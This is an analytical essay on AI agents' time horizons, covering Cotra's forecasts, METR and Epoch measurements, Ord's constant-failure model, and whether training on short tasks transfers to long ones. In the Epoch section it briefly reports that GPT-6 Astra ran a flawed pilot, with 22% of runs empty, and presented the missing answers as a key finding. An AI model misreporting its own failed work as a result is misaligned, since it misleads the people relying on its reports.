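The same growth rate allows a rough check on Cotra's range. If it held from GPT-3 until 2026, the largest training runs are now equivalent to about $1.5\times10^{29}$ operations with 2020 methods. That is about a seventieth of the bottom of her range, and models can already do some software tasks that would take a person a week. She was estimating the computation needed to train an AI that could do far more than that, so the comparison doesn't refute her, but it does make it hard to believe that each piece of feedback had to cover a week of work.

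Cotra, who now works at METR, has revised her forecasts again. In January 2026 her median guess was that the best model would have a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100 hours and suggested that time horizons may not mean much beyond that point.

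Cotra's reason is that long projects are easier to split up than short ones. Dividing the debugging of one failing test among several people wouldn't help, because each step depends on the one before. Month-long projects often benefit from being split, and year-long projects nearly always do. If long projects could always be split into short enough tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Her argument is about what agents can do, but it also applies to training. A trainer might need to teach the two-month planning task but not the whole project.

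### Week-long tasks, and the judgment gap

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of models' time horizons. It estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The old suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) estimated a slightly faster doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but the tasks have changed since that estimate. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a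 sizable share of computing budgets. At tenfold a year, growth has not slowed much so far.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

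Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one test, METR's staff scored models' designs for new AI evaluations, and none was good enough for METR to use. Still, Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably doesn't take weeks, so task length can't fully explain this gap. A trainer has no quick way to check whether such a score is right, which is also true of the results of many long jobs.

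### Tests on real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on regular tasks done by Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, so someone would still have had to reject or fix the work.

The models failed mostly on judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Models did better at coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the standard.

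The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures were due to work below a professional standard, and another 35.7% to incomplete or malformed work. These results come from models of GPT-5's generation, so they don't show how well today's agents would do.

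In its first *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published in September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives more sobering figures from inside OpenAI's own research teams. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of task, with the agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

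*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart, using the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas a request from a colleague usually assumes knowledge of the project. The gap is a good reason not to read "a work week" as a week of an actual job.

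### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. With $h=40$ hours, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 1.7% an hour. The agent succeeds at 80% of 13-hour tasks and at 6% of 160-hour ones, which is about a month of work.

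If the model is right, ability on long tasks is just reliability on short ones. Halving the hourly failure rate doubles the time horizon, whether the training used short tasks or long ones.

The model also predicts that the 80% point is always 32% of the 50% point. Newer data don't fit this very well:

| | 50% point | 80% point predicted | 80% point reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
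| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | A little over 1 hour |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, October 2026 | About 2.7 hours | About 50 minutes | 16 minutes |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the 80% figure for GPT-5. The last row is rough. Its 50% point assumes that OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks take three hours each, and its 80% point is Naam's figure, adjusted.

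In every row, agents are less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. They should therefore also do better on long ones. METR fits each model's results with

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The two points for Opus 4.6 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope would complete about 30% of month-long tasks, five times as many as Ord's model predicts, but it would drop below 80% on tasks of under four hours.

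Part of the mismatch arises because a few odd failures on trivial tasks flatten METR's fitted curve. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% point fell to 9 hours and the 80% point nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which brought the ratio between them much closer to Ord's. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve.

The rest probably comes from differences between tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six attempts would all succeed on fewer than 2% of them. So GPT-5 seems to have failed mostly because there were kinds of work it couldn't do, rather than because it made random slips.

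Ord's formula can still hold for each kind of task separately. Suppose an agent's half-success point is 80 hours on familiar tasks and 10 hours on unfamiliar ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. The agent succeeds on half of the 24-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 6 hours. At 96 hours, four times the overall half-success point, it still succeeds on 22% of tasks, and nearly all of those are familiar ones. More practice at being careful would help with the familiar tasks, but the agent may need training on the unfamiliar kind of work to improve at it.

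### Three readings, and what they predict for a month

METR's results could mean that training on short tasks improves performance on long ones. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shorter Sudoku puzzles did better on longer ones. A work month is two doublings beyond a work week, so if the trend continues, models would succeed at half of METR's month-long tasks in about seven months. Completing 90% of them would take about 17 months, because under Ord's model that requires succeeding at half of tasks that take about 1,050 hours, which is nearly five doublings away.

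Even on this reading, very short tasks eventually stop being useful for training. An agent that succeeds on half of 160-hour tasks would fail fewer than 1% of two-hour tasks. In 87% of groups of sixteen attempts, every attempt would succeed, and those groups would give the group-relative method no training signal. The trainer would need longer or harder tasks to find the agent's mistakes.

There may also be little transfer to explain, because laboratories already train on long episodes. Attempts in QwenGyre's training averaged about two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people. At five times human speed, a week of human work takes eight hours, so a week-long test would be only a few times longer than the training attempts. A month-long software project would need episodes of about 32 hours, which would be expensive but possible. A month of running the shop would still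 take a month, so if this explanation is right, agents will improve slowly at jobs like that.

The tests may also favour work that a computer can check, which reinforcement learning improves most. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's steady trend comes partly from its choice of curve and partly from using tasks that developers are already trying to improve on. A few tasks can also change a model's result substantially. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7.

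METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. If checkability is what matters, agents will become good at month-long projects that come with a thorough test suite, while remaining weak at running a shop or choosing a research direction. Longer training episodes wouldn't fix that without a better reward.

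The last of the three has the most direct support, since models fall short on judgment even in tasks that aren't long. It doesn't settle whether models came to do week-long software tasks through transfer from short tasks, training on long episodes, or both. A laboratory could separate the two by training two copies of a model with the same computing budget, limiting one to hour-long episodes, and testing both on week-long tasks with automatic grading. No leading laboratory seems to have published such a comparison, or even the typical length of its training episodes.

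Outside evaluators can't supply the missing information either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That would probably include the length of Anthropic's training episodes.
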